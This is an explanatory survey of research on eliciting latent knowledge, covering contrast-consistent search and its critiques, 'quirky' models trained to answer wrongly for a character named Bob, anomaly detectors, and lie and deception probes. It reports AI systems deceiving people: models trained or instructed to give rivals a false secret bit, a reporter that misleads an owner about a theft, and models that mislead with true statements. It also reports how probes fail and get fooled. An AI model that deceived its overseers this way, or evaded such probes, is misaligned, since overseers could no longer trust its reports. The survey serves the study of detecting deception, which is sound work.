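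The breaker responds with a reporter that learns to look consistent. It starts from the human simulator's answers, searches for groups of facts where these would show a telltale correlation, and adjusts the answers to cancel it. Most of this work depends only on the human model of the world. The reporter also has to find out in which direction people are mistaken about X, but a model twice as large as the human one could be enough for that, while the predictor might be a trillion times larger. Cheating could then take less computation than translating honestly. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some cheating strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. They called this argument "very far from watertight" and thought that a better check might still favour the direct translator.

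CCS checks only that an answer and its negation get consistent probabilities, one question at a time, and a human simulator passes that test by reporting what a person would believe. Suppose the thief has replaced the camera's picture and nobody can tell. A person watching is confident that the diamond is there, so the human simulator gives "Yes" 0.99 and "No" 0.01. The direct translator gives "Yes" 0.01 and "No" 0.99. Both have a loss of 0.0001.

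Burns expected this difficulty and proposed a way around it. He guessed that a model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features, perhaps its own view, a typical human's view and a misaligned AI's view. Researchers could find them all with a method like CCS and then work out which was which. On questions too hard for any person, the feature for the human view should give probabilities near 50%, while the feature for the model's own view should give probabilities near 0% or 100%. This test would work for an unsolved scientific problem, but not for the SmartVault, where people who have watched a clear video of a diamond wrongly feel sure that it is there.

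### Random words and Alice's opinion

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues disputed the premise that few features besides truth satisfy the CCS loss. They cited the 2021 report for the aim of eliciting a language model's latent knowledge, which they wanted to use to detect dishonesty. They concluded that CCS doesn't elicit this knowledge.

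Their main theorem has a one-line proof. Let *h* be any rule that assigns each question a one or a zero, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If the probe outputs *p*(yes) = *h* and *p*(no) = 1 − *h*, the consistency term is [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0. The confidence term is also zero, because one of the two probabilities is zero. The probe therefore reaches the lowest possible loss by answering every question with *h*.

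Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a further theorem covers the general case. Take any probe and any list of answers one would like it to give. Wherever the two disagree, replace each probability *p* with 1 − *p*. The probe now gives the desired answers, and its loss hasn't changed. (This holds for a symmetrical version of the loss, because the original slightly favours low probabilities. Under the original, swapping *p*(yes) and *p*(no) does the same job, as the top two rows of the first table show.)

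These results show that such probes exist, but, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged, not that one direction in a real model's activations can implement them or that training would find them. A linear probe can use only what the model represents along a line, which rules out most arbitrary ways of sorting questions. The theorems do refute the argument that logical consistency is enough to identify truth. If CCS finds truth, it does so because truth happens to be prominent in the activations, which the loss doesn't guarantee. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the same hidden assumption, that knowledge has to be the most prominent feature left after normalisation removes the difference between "Yes" and "No".

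Farquhar and colleagues then made another feature prominent by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. They used three models, the largest of which was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. Unsupervised probes on Chinchilla judged the reviews well without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, when the words were added. Many of the CCS probes now sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word, while others, which differed only in their random starting values, did not.

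A probe that detected only "Banana" would respond the same way to both halves of a pair, since both contain the word, and its very high loss would put it in the bottom row of the first table. To get a low loss, the probe must respond to a combination, for instance "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". So the model's activations apparently contained a direction for that combination, which is strange because it is hard to see what use the model would have for it.

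The next experiment was closer to a human simulator. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everybody copies, then gave her opinion of the review, randomly chosen as positive or negative. Unsupervised probes on Chinchilla accurately predicted Alice's stated opinion and no longer tracked whether the review itself was positive or negative. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions showed a similar pattern, but the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her view several times.

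Farquhar and colleagues warned in a footnote that the probes may not have found Alice's beliefs, since the results fit equally well if the probes detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. Their third experiment avoids this problem because Alice doesn't state a view on the final example. She sorts texts by topic and, in the examples shown, answers correctly except about companies, where she gives wrong answers because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer about companies while doing well on other topics. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly kept giving the correct answer, so the effect was weaker in this more realistic test.

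Ordinary changes to a prompt's wording also affected the probes' performance. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes on Chinchilla did poorly with a standard prompt and better when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally. That instruction shouldn't alter what the model knows. Without labels, an experimenter would have no principled way to choose between the prompts.

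Burns had guessed in the forum post that a model would carry only a few truth-like features, which in a sense answered the Alice objection before it was raised. Farquhar and colleagues disagreed. They argued that a model would predict internet text better if it represented the beliefs of political groups, cultures, people with various superstitions and many famous individuals, and that each of these sets of beliefs would be about as consistent as knowledge is. Neither side had counted such features in a large model. Burns's plan depends on there being few of them, but the objection holds if even one misleading feature is more prominent than the truth.

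### How much the loss contributed

Other critics accepted that the probes had found something but asked what made them accurate. Burns and colleagues also tested principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most and does not use the CCS loss. They applied it to the difference between the two activations in each contrast pair and reached 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS (see the table above). Scott Emmons, whom Farquhar and colleagues credit with the observation, pointed out that most of the accuracy must therefore come from the contrast pairs. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would.

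A little algebra makes the similarity less surprising. Let *a* and *b* be the scores that a direction assigns to the two halves of a pair. Normalisation gives both an average of zero, so the variance that PCA maximises is

E[(*a* − *b*)²] = E[*a*²] + E[*b*²] − 2E[*ab*].

The squared terms grow when the scores are far from zero, which is a kind of confidence. The last term raises the total when the two scores have opposite signs, which is a kind of consistency. PCA on pair differences therefore rewards a rough version of the consistency condition. Farquhar and colleagues reasoned that PCA ignores this condition, and took the agreement between the methods as a sign that the condition has little effect. Because PCA partly rewards consistency, the agreement is weaker evidence about whether consistency matters. Emmons's point still holds, because a standard method gets nearly all of the gain once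 the pairs exist.

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) measured the accuracy of untrained probes, left at their random starting values. On some easy datasets they averaged 75%. Part of this comes from the scoring, which reverses any probe that does worse than 50%, but a random direction evidently also picks up much real signal. One of the inventors of CCS replied below the post that going from 75% to 95% still cuts errors to a fifth. He doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets, but agreed that later studies should use them as the baseline.

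Roger also asked whether CCS had found the only truth direction. He ran it repeatedly on UnifiedQA and on the text predictor GPT-J, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. After 20 rounds, accuracy had dropped only slightly. He concluded that there were at least 20 candidates for the model's beliefs and that choosing among them would take much more information than Burns had supposed. The reply was that the 20 probes might all divide statements into the same two groups. If true and false statements form two well-separated clouds in a space of a thousand dimensions, many planes fit between them, and a user who wants answers can use any of them.

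Another of Roger's experiments supports that reply. He took the difference between the average activation for true statements and the average for false ones, and erased that direction from the data. Both CCS and labelled probes then did no better than chance. So one direction held all the information a linear probe could use, though CCS hadn't found it. The disagreement among the 20 probes would matter most on questions they answered differently, which Roger's datasets weren't designed to include.

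He also found that the CCS loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that always answers 0.4 (fourth row of the first table). The trained probes were often confident that both halves of a pair were true, or that both were false, and the answers were right because averaging hid the contradiction. This is awkward for a method justified by logical consistency. The inventor replied that accuracy mattered more than loss, and that users could always include the questions they cared about in the unlabelled training data. With GPT-J, adding "That's right!" to the end of the text sometimes spoiled the results at the last layer, though less so at an earlier one.

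In a talk on *Cognitive Dissonance*, a paper he wrote with Liu and others, Stephen Casper argued against treating a probe's advantage over the model's own answers as evidence that the probe has found latent knowledge. He attributed the advantage mainly to calibration, since a probe learns from many examples of a task while the model has to answer without any. The CCS results fit this explanation fairly well. Calibration alone raised zero-shot accuracy by 4.4 points, slightly more than half of the gap between the raw answers and CCS.

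### Directions learned from labels

A logistic regression trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues. The models still represented the sentiment of the reviews when the prompt mentioned Alice or included the word "banana", and the labels were enough for the regression to find it. Other researchers used labels from the start.

Li, Patel and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), trained probes on separate parts of a language model to distinguish true answers from false ones. They then shifted the activations of the parts where the probes worked best in the "true" direction as the model wrote, which made its answers more truthful. Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), used simple statements that were clearly true or false, such as comparisons of numbers. They computed the direction from the average activation for false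 statements to the average for true ones, and found that it often separated true from false statements on other subjects too. They could also make a model treat false statements as true by shifting its activations along this direction.

These interventions showed that changing the direction changes the output, which bears on the 2021 report's requirement that a feature play a causal role before it counts as knowledge. But Christiano and colleagues asked for something narrower, a feature that helps the model do its own task well by tracking the fact. A direction for "what people accept as true" would also change the output if altered, and it would be very useful to a model that predicts human text.

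Li and colleagues' title refers to "eliciting truthful answers", and Marks and Tegmark's to linear structure in true and false datasets. Neither mentions latent knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues grouped both papers with methods that "train probes to discover latent knowledge". They also pointed out that the labels in all such methods record what people know, or what people think the model knows, and that nobody has a procedure for labelling what the model actually knows.

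### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Some later work repaired the method without changing what it looks for. Schouten and Bloem (2025) argued that the probe should aim for relative consistency and recast the search as an eigenvalue problem, a standard matrix calculation with an exact solution. Their version doesn't depend on random starting values and performed about as well as CCS. They described CCS as a way to test whether a model represents "binary features, such as sentence truth", which is more modest than the original description and, given the banana experiment, more accurate.

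*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, including Roger, 2026) reports a broader test of methods for steering models on tasks beyond human supervision. It compares CCS and PCA with prompting methods and with a probe that learns from easy labelled examples. The researchers trained the probe on one of Marks and Tegmark's sets of number comparisons, then had it judge much harder material, such as worked solutions to maths problems. This directly tests whether a truth direction generalises from what people can label to what they can't. The models were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

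The first experiments, like those of Farquhar and colleagues, used data with prominent features other than truth, but most of these features were more natural. Most methods sorted political claims by political leaning, even though the prompt asked whether the claims were true. On online comments, the methods picked up toxicity instead of the property the prompt asked for. Combining many PCA directions avoided this problem on the political claims but not on the comments.

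Canavan and colleagues then varied the balance between right and wrong answers. Burns and colleagues had used equal numbers of each, and a forum post, *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023), had objected that choosing a balanced set already uses the labels. Balance matters because of the normalisation step. If the correct answer to every training question is "Yes", then all the "Yes" texts are true, and subtracting their average removes the signal for truth along with the signal for the word. Canavan and colleagues tested sequences of safe and malicious computer commands, using training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. The unbalanced sets resemble what someone looking for a rare act of sabotage would have. The unsupervised methods did badly even on the balanced set, partly because they picked up the length of the sequence, and they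 often got worse as malicious examples became rarer.

Finally, they mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good truth score should stay near the middle for the opinions. Many methods gave scores at least as confident for the opinions as for the maths, and one prompting method scored every liberal answer as correct.

No method, including a new one that combined the CCS loss with easy labelled examples, did reliably well on all three challenges. Canavan and colleagues therefore warned that a probe could learn the wrong feature and keep giving confident answers without anyone noticing, because people would use these methods where they have no labels.

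### How close these methods come to the 2021 problem

Of the five conditions, truth directions best meet the one requiring low overhead. The probe is tiny, the language model is unchanged, and each question requires only two extra passes over a short text. (Altering the activations, as Li and colleagues did, does change the model's behaviour and could make it worse at other tasks.) The outputs are also plain answers to plain questions, but many of the questions are about a review or passage in the prompt, so these tests have no equivalent of a theft that happens off camera.

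CCS comes close to the situation of a questioner who can't check the answers, because it uses labels only to balance the datasets and to choose which end of the direction means "true". A direction found with labels fits that situation only when researchers test it on harder questions than they used in training, as Canavan and colleagues did.

The condition about the human simulator is a bigger problem. In nearly all of Burns and colleagues' data, the correct answer is the one a careful person would give, so a human simulator fits the training questions, as the condition requires, but also fits the test questions. A score of 71% or even 100% on the test questions would therefore not show which reporter the probe had become. The experiments with Alice were more informative because they separated the truth from somebody's opinion of it, and in those experiments CCS often followed the opinion.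 *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) separated the two by using models trained to give wrong answers. Burns and colleagues had named lie detection as a good stress test for CCS, but said that they knew of no suitable set-up for it.

Burns and colleagues didn't claim that CCS meets the remaining requirement, that a method work however training has shaped the model. CCS needs a single direction that separates true from false, and it needs the model to be actively evaluating whether the text is true. They said it was unclear when either condition holds. The failures since then have occurred in ordinary language models that nobody had trained to hide anything. In Chinchilla, a linear probe trained with labels could read the truth about the reviews, but adding one irrelevant word to the end of the prompt made CCS miss it.

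## Models trained to give wrong answers, and a new definition of the term

Burns and colleagues had no set-up for testing probes on untruthful models. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built one in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, released in December 2023 and revised in 2024. They trained 96 language models to answer correctly for one named character and wrongly for another, then tested whether probes could still find the right answer. They also used the full phrase "eliciting latent knowledge" in the title and gave it a new definition.

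### From training a model to searching its activations

Christiano and colleagues asked how to train a model to "report its latent knowledge" of events off camera. In the abstract of the quirky models paper, the aim of ELK is instead to find patterns in a model's activations that "robustly track the true state of the world". Such patterns would matter most where people can't easily check an answer and have no reason to trust what the model says.

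A solution to the 2021 problem is a training method, which may change the predictor itself as long as it needs few extra resources. Under the new definition, the researcher searches an already trained model without changing it. The 2021 reporter answers questions in plain language, while a pattern in activations yields a score for a statement that somebody else has to supply. The 2021 problem also requires a method that works whatever training has done to the model's insides. In place of this worst-case requirement, the new definition has only the word "robustly". In the experiments, that means a probe trained on truthful answers to easy questions should also work on hard questions that the model answers falsely. Unlike the worst-case requirement, this can be measured in an experiment.

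The mention of truth is a less obvious change. The 2021 report accepted a false answer if the model didn't know the right one, but a pattern that tracks the true state of the world would have to be right even where the model is wrong. In practice, Mallen and colleagues didn't require this of probes. They compared each probe with what the model itself could answer when it was being truthful.

They described their work as an extension of the 2021 report, and there is a good case for that. The report had called approaches based on interpretability closely related to its own, and the first strategy it considered was to "generalize from easy questions to hard questions", which is close to what the quirky models test. Christiano and colleagues found this strategy plausible at first sight, and rejected it only because they could describe a possible model on which it would fail. Trying it on real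 models was a sensible next step. But someone who knew the term only from the new definition would not learn from it that there was also a worst-case problem, or that the strategy being tested had already failed to solve that problem in theory.

The older sense remained in use, even among people close to the paper. A post by EleutherAI, the research group that included Belrose, a co-author of the paper, describes ELK as constructing a reliable method for eliciting information that capable systems must contain, even when they have an incentive to conceal it. The same post uses a score on the quirky models as its primary metric for an ELK method.

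### Alice, Bob and the harder questions

Five of the twelve datasets are arithmetic, and the rest cover capital cities, the hemispheres and populations of cities, authors, school science, the sentiment of a text and whether one sentence follows from another. Every prompt names a character. The model learns to answer correctly when the name is Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it is Bob. Each dataset has its own faulty rule, which gives the right answer only some of the time. Since the same network answers for both characters, it has to keep the ability to answer correctly while following the faulty rule on Bob's prompts.

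In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later trained new models on modified versions of these datasets. The models often learned the correct answers first and Bob's errors afterwards, which fits the idea that they retain knowledge of the correct answers after learning the errors.

Each question also has a difficulty rating. In the main test, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on Alice's easy questions, with the right answers as labels, and then applied it to Bob's hard ones. The probe therefore has to generalize both from truthful to untruthful answers and from easy to hard questions. Someone supervising a powerful model might likewise have reliable labels only for simple cases in which the model behaved well.

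A probe can read any of the network's layers, and picking the one that works best on Bob's questions would use answers that the method isn't supposed to have. The paper proposes a rule that needs only the kind of data the probe was trained on. It selects the earliest layer whose AUROC exceeds 0.5, the score expected from guessing, by at least 95% as much as the best layer's does. If the best layer scores 0.90, which is 0.40 above chance, the rule selects the first layer to score at least 0.88.

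To score the probes, the researchers asked how much of the damage done by "Bob" a probe could undo:

recovered gap = (*P* − *F*) / (*C* − *F*).

Here *F*, the floor, is the AUROC of the model's own output on Bob's questions, measured against the truth. The ceiling *C* is the same figure for Alice's questions, and *P* is the probe's AUROC on Bob's. For hard questions the floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe's score 0.79, which gives

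(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.26 / 0.34 ≈ 0.76.

The published figure is 75%, and the difference presumably comes from rounding. It is measured against what the model could say when speaking to Alice, and the model sometimes got hard questions wrong for her too, so a probe that recovered the whole gap would still make mistakes. At an AUROC of 0.79, the best probe ranks a false statement above a true one in about a fifth of pairs.

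That probe was a logistic regression on contrast pairs. It recovered 89% of the gap on questions no harder than those in its training data. Probes worked best in the middle layers, where their predictions usually matched the model's knowledge regardless of its output. *MechELK* (2026) uses the models and TruthfulQA as benchmarks, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites the models as evidence that linear probes can recover correct answers when the output is wrong.

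Two probes fitted without labels to all the examples, both Alice's and Bob's, did much worse, recovering only 15% and 36% of the gap. This is probably because what a character would answer is as consistent a feature as the truth, which is also why contrast-consistent search followed Alice's opinion in the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues.

Unsupervised probes do better when the experimenter chooses their training examples. In EleutherAI's experiments, a probe fitted without labels to Alice's easy questions had an average AUROC of 0.611 on Bob's hard ones, against 0.63 for a simple labelled probe. These averages are lower than the 0.79 above because they include layers where probes work badly. Leaving Bob out of the training data is a form of supervision, because someone has to know which answers to trust. The team hoped to improve the results by also requiring a probe to give paraphrases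 of a statement the same score. Their best settings reached 0.648, and they judged the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful".

### Noticing that something is wrong

Mallen and colleagues also tried mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags inputs that a model processes unusually. The method doesn't work out the right answer, but it separated Bob's prompts from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

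The figure is less impressive than it looks, as Johnston and colleagues found when they returned to the datasets. A standard detector for this purpose uses the Mahalanobis distance,

√[(**x** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)],

where **x** holds the activations on a new input, and **μ** and Σ are the average and the covariance of the activations on trusted inputs. A deviation counts for more in a direction along which the trusted inputs hardly vary. In the original data every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could score well merely by noticing a different name.

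Johnston and colleagues therefore used sixteen names for truthful characters and sixteen for untruthful ones, and tested the detectors on names absent from the trusted examples. With one detector on Mistral 7B, the extra names made the task easier on modular addition but at least as hard on every other dataset they compared. Across datasets, the Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. Arithmetic remained easy, but many of the Llama scores on other subjects were close to chance, partly because Llama had barely learned to treat the two groups of characters differently. They concluded that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks".

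### Why use questions with known answers?

Mallen and colleagues study hard-to-verify knowledge with questions about sums and capital cities, whose answers are easy to check. They argue that an experiment needs ground truth, since otherwise nobody could tell whether a method worked.

They also argued that a probe that is unreliable on its own can still be useful if its errors differ from those of other sources. Suppose human reviewers miss 10% of thefts from the vault and a probe misses 20%. If their errors are independent, both miss only 2%. If the probe misses every theft the reviewers miss, 10% still go undetected. Requiring different errors is much less demanding than solving the worst-case problem, and the approach resembles the advice in the 2021 report's appendix to train many reporters and act on any warning. But the probe must not fail in exactly the cases that matter, and the training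 data can't guarantee that.

On Alice's questions, the right answer and the answer the model is about to give are nearly always the same, so a probe trained on those questions could be reading either. Mallen and colleagues recognised this ambiguity, and their results in the middle layers are evidence that the probes there mostly read the right answer. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, showed how badly things can turn out when a probe instead reads the answer the model is about to give.

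In that study, a model's instructions contain a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. Reward training taught a version of Gemma-2-9B to tell allies the true bit and rivals the opposite, and it gave the wrong bit in every rival conversation tested. A probe trained to read the true bit in conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals at the last layer, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. The true bit was still recoverable, because a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. In conversations with allies, the true bit is also the answer the task calls for, so labels from those conversations can't distinguish the two. With rivals they are opposites, so the probe that scored 0.006 for the true bit scores 0.994 for the answer the task calls for.

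Jayabahu also compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, which was instructed to deceive rivals but had no special training. Both probes scored perfectly on new conversations with allies, so someone who could check only those conversations would have had no reason to prefer either. On the same set of conversations with rivals, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080.

In the reward-trained Gemma, even the probe trained on allies read the bit correctly at earlier layers, which agrees with the results from the quirky models. The layer rule would probably have picked one of those layers. However, the bit is written in the prompt, and an early layer may only be keeping a copy of it. When one instructed version of Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the ally-trained probe stayed between 0.374 and 0.551 at every layer sampled. That model got only 73% of its answers to allies right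 and lied to rivals only about half the time, which weakens the evidence. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that some middle layer will always separate what a model knows from what it will say.

### What the design keeps of the 2021 problem

This ambiguity has the same form as the one between the direct translator and the human simulator, so the quirky models come closer to meeting the second of the five conditions than most earlier tests of probes. But the false reporter here differs from the human simulator because it reports what the model will output, while the human simulator predicts what a person would believe. A well-informed person gives the true answer to a sum or a question about a capital city, on Bob's prompts as well as Alice's. A probe that tracked what an informed person would say would therefore get a perfect score on the test, but would still classify the diamond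 as safe after a theft that nobody could detect.

The design imitates the first condition well, because the probes trained on labels are given no answers to Bob's questions or to hard ones. Like earlier probes, it also meets the requirement to add little computation. A probe's output on a statement answers a plain question about the world, as the fifth condition requires. An anomaly detector's warning does not meet that condition, because it can show the owner that something unusual has happened in the vault but not whether the diamond is there.

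The remaining condition is that a method work however training has shaped the model, and the evidence for this covers a narrow range of cases. The experimenters trained the models to make errors tied to a name, "Bob", so the models could switch cleanly between two ways of answering. The questions use concepts that people already have, so ontology mismatch can't arise. Mallen and colleagues also said they had not tested deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. The errors tied to Bob serve no goal of the model's, and the fine-tuning did not reward it for making the truth hard to find.

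## From latent knowledge to lie detection

Whether a quirky model lies when it gives Bob a wrong answer depends on what counts as a lie. Several research groups have built lie detectors for language models, and each had to choose a definition of lying. Readers often find this work grouped with the 2021 problem. LessWrong's page on eliciting latent knowledge, for instance, lists posts about lie detectors and deception probes alongside Christiano's posts. But the human simulator in that problem can give the wrong answer about the diamond without lying in any ordinary sense.

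### Falsehoods, lies and simulated beliefs

Four properties of a statement are easy to confuse: it may be false, the model may represent it as false, the model may intend it to mislead, and it may be what an evaluator would believe after seeing the same evidence. In the SmartVault example, a statement can have some of these properties without the others. The table covers the case where a thief has taken the diamond and left no visible trace.

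| Answer and source | False? | Does the system represent it as false? | Does the system intend to mislead? | Would the owner believe it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The diamond is there", from a system the thief has also fooled | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "The diamond is there", from a human simulator | Yes | Yes, in the predictor | Not necessarily | Yes |
| "The diamond is there", from a system covering up the theft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
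| "The camera shows a diamond", from a system covering up the theft | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The diamond is gone", from a direct translator | No | No | No | No |

The human simulator follows the same procedure whether the person it imitates is right or wrong, and it can mislead the owner without intending to. Christiano and colleagues left such intentions out of the problem. According to their report, an evaluator who learned that the video was misleading would not need to understand anything else about the AI's mental state. They also listed defining "honesty" as a problem they were not working on.

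Researchers who build detectors usually define lying more broadly than everyday usage does. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2024) calls it a lie when a model has an incentive to say something false and does so although it demonstrably "knows" the truth. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, drops the incentive but requires the model to believe its statement is false at the moment it makes it. The study notes that ordinary usage typically also requires an intention to deceive. Someone could stretch these definitions to cover the human simulator, since the predictor and the reporter belong to one network and the predictor has inferred the theft. But Cooney and colleagues require the belief to be present at the moment of speaking so that a detector has some signal of lying to find, and a human simulator may produce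 none.

A definition based on falsehood also leaves out deception by true statements. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably mislead without saying anything false. A probe that detects only statements the model represents as false would miss a true but misleading statement such as "The camera shows a diamond".

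### Classifiers for true and false sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on a language model's activations to tell true sentences from false ones. They wrote 6,084 sentences on six topics, mostly from tables of facts. To make a sentence false, they swapped in a value from another row, so "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't simply learn the facts of a topic.

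At the best layer, the classifier's average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Asking OPT directly, after showing it a few labelled examples, gave only about 54%. On 245 sentences that OPT had generated itself, the classifier's accuracy at the best layer fell to 64%. Using some of the labelled sentences to adjust the cut-off raised this to 71%.

Most of Azaria and Mitchell's paper has little to do with lying, despite its title. In the main test, the model only reads sentences that somebody else wrote. Azaria and Mitchell wanted to catch confident errors, and they explained how a model could make one while internally representing it as false. A model writes one word at a time and can't take a word back, so once it has begun "Pluto is the smallest", it may have no easy way to finish the sentence truthfully. They cite Burns and colleagues for a rival method that needs two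 versions of every question and training data from the same topic, but they don't cite the 2021 report.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, refer to the 2021 report as one of the safety research programmes in which lie detection would have clear applications. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and added "not" to some of the sentences. Accuracy on the original scientific facts was 81 to 83%, depending on the layer. On the negated versions it was 37 to 41%, worse than guessing. A classifier that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, so the classifiers had apparently learned something about negation. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60%.

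Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search on pairs made of a sentence and its negation. The loss was very low, but the accuracy was between 50 and 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave sentences without a negation an average score of 0.968 and sentences with one 0.035, so it had mostly learned to detect the word "not". Normalisation should have prevented this, and they accept that a better version might.

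Better normalisation wouldn't answer their conceptual objection, which resembles the theorems of Farquhar and colleagues. For any property *P* of a sentence *x*, such as being commonly believed,

Pr(*x* and *P*) + Pr(not *x*, or not *P*) = 1,

because the second event is just the negation of the first. A probe for "true and commonly believed" therefore passes the consistency test as well as a probe for "true" does. Labels don't remove the ambiguity either, since researchers can label only sentences whose truth they are sure of, and those sentences are nearly all commonly believed too. If some labels are wrong, a probe for common belief may even score higher, just as the human simulator does.

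Even an accurate probe might not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them. For information to count as a belief, the model must also use it in its own task. Levinstein and Herrmann take this condition from the philosopher Harding, and it resembles the causal link in the 2021 report's signs of knowledge.

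Another problem with contrast-consistent search is that its loss doesn't reward probabilities that match the model's own confidence. Suppose the model is 60% confident in a sentence. A probe that outputs 0.6 for the sentence and 0.4 for its negation has a loss of 0.4² = 0.16, while one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards certainty whatever the model's confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann consider it an open empirical question whether language models have beliefs, and they expect beliefs to be useful for predicting text.

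*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested the 2023 classifier on altered versions of the statements used to train it and concluded that representations of truthfulness "rely on superficial resemblance".

### Interrogating the model, and probing for deceit

Pacchiardi and colleagues built a lie detector that needs no access to the model's activations. After a suspicious answer, they ask the model a fixed set of yes-or-no questions unrelated to the subject, and a logistic regression classifies the pattern of replies. They trained the detector on lies that GPT-3.5 told when prompted to. They report that it also worked on other models, on models fine-tuned to lie, on lies that flatter the user's opinion, and on lies that arose in realistic settings such as sales. In their abstract, they present this as a step towards general-purpose lie detection and don't mention latent knowledge.

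A lying model can give itself away without confessing, as one of the authors explained in a forum comment, *I don't find the lie detection results that surprising*. On one dataset, he asked whether the previous statement was accurate. The lying model said yes 73% of the time and the honest model 95%. He called a "yes" strong evidence of honesty, but it seems weak. If half of the models are lying, a "yes" raises the chance of honesty only from 50% to 57%, since 95 / (95 + 73) ≈ 0.57. A "no" is stronger evidence, raising the chance of lying from 50% to 84%. A classifier can combine many weak clues of this kind.

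Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tried to detect intent more directly in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. As Cooney and colleagues describe the method, a system prompt tells the model to be honest or to deceive, and the model then processes a statement from Azaria and Mitchell's collection without its last five words. The probe learns to distinguish the two instructions using activations on the final part of the shortened text. In use, it averages its score over a model's whole reply. Because the training texts stop before the end of the statement, the probe has to rely on something other than whether the finished statement is true. That could be an intention to deceive or just a trace of the instruction.

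The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

False alarms would be a problem with either figure. If 100 replies in 100,000 are deceptive, the corrected probe catches 73 of them and also flags about 1,000 honest replies, so roughly one flagged reply in fifteen is deceptive. With the original figure, it would be one in eleven.

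### Why examples of deception are hard to label

Testing a deception detector requires replies that are known to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such replies are not yet available. They care most about strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal.

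Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. Smith and colleagues place a model trained to give wrong answers to a user with a certain name closer to the dog than to the poker player. The quirky models' errors for Bob belong in the same place on the scale. A detector might work perfectly on bluffs and miss such learned habits, or the other way round.

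Role-play makes labelling even harder. In one example from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who knows of a breach at a secure facility and must answer the president's questions about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, in the style of a novel. MASK counts the reply as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If a model treats the prompt as fiction, it is unclear why it would be trying to deceive anyone, since an actor who says false things on stage isn't trying to deceive the audience.

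A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They concluded that Gemini had probably come to believe it was Qwen, in which case it was sincere when it said so.

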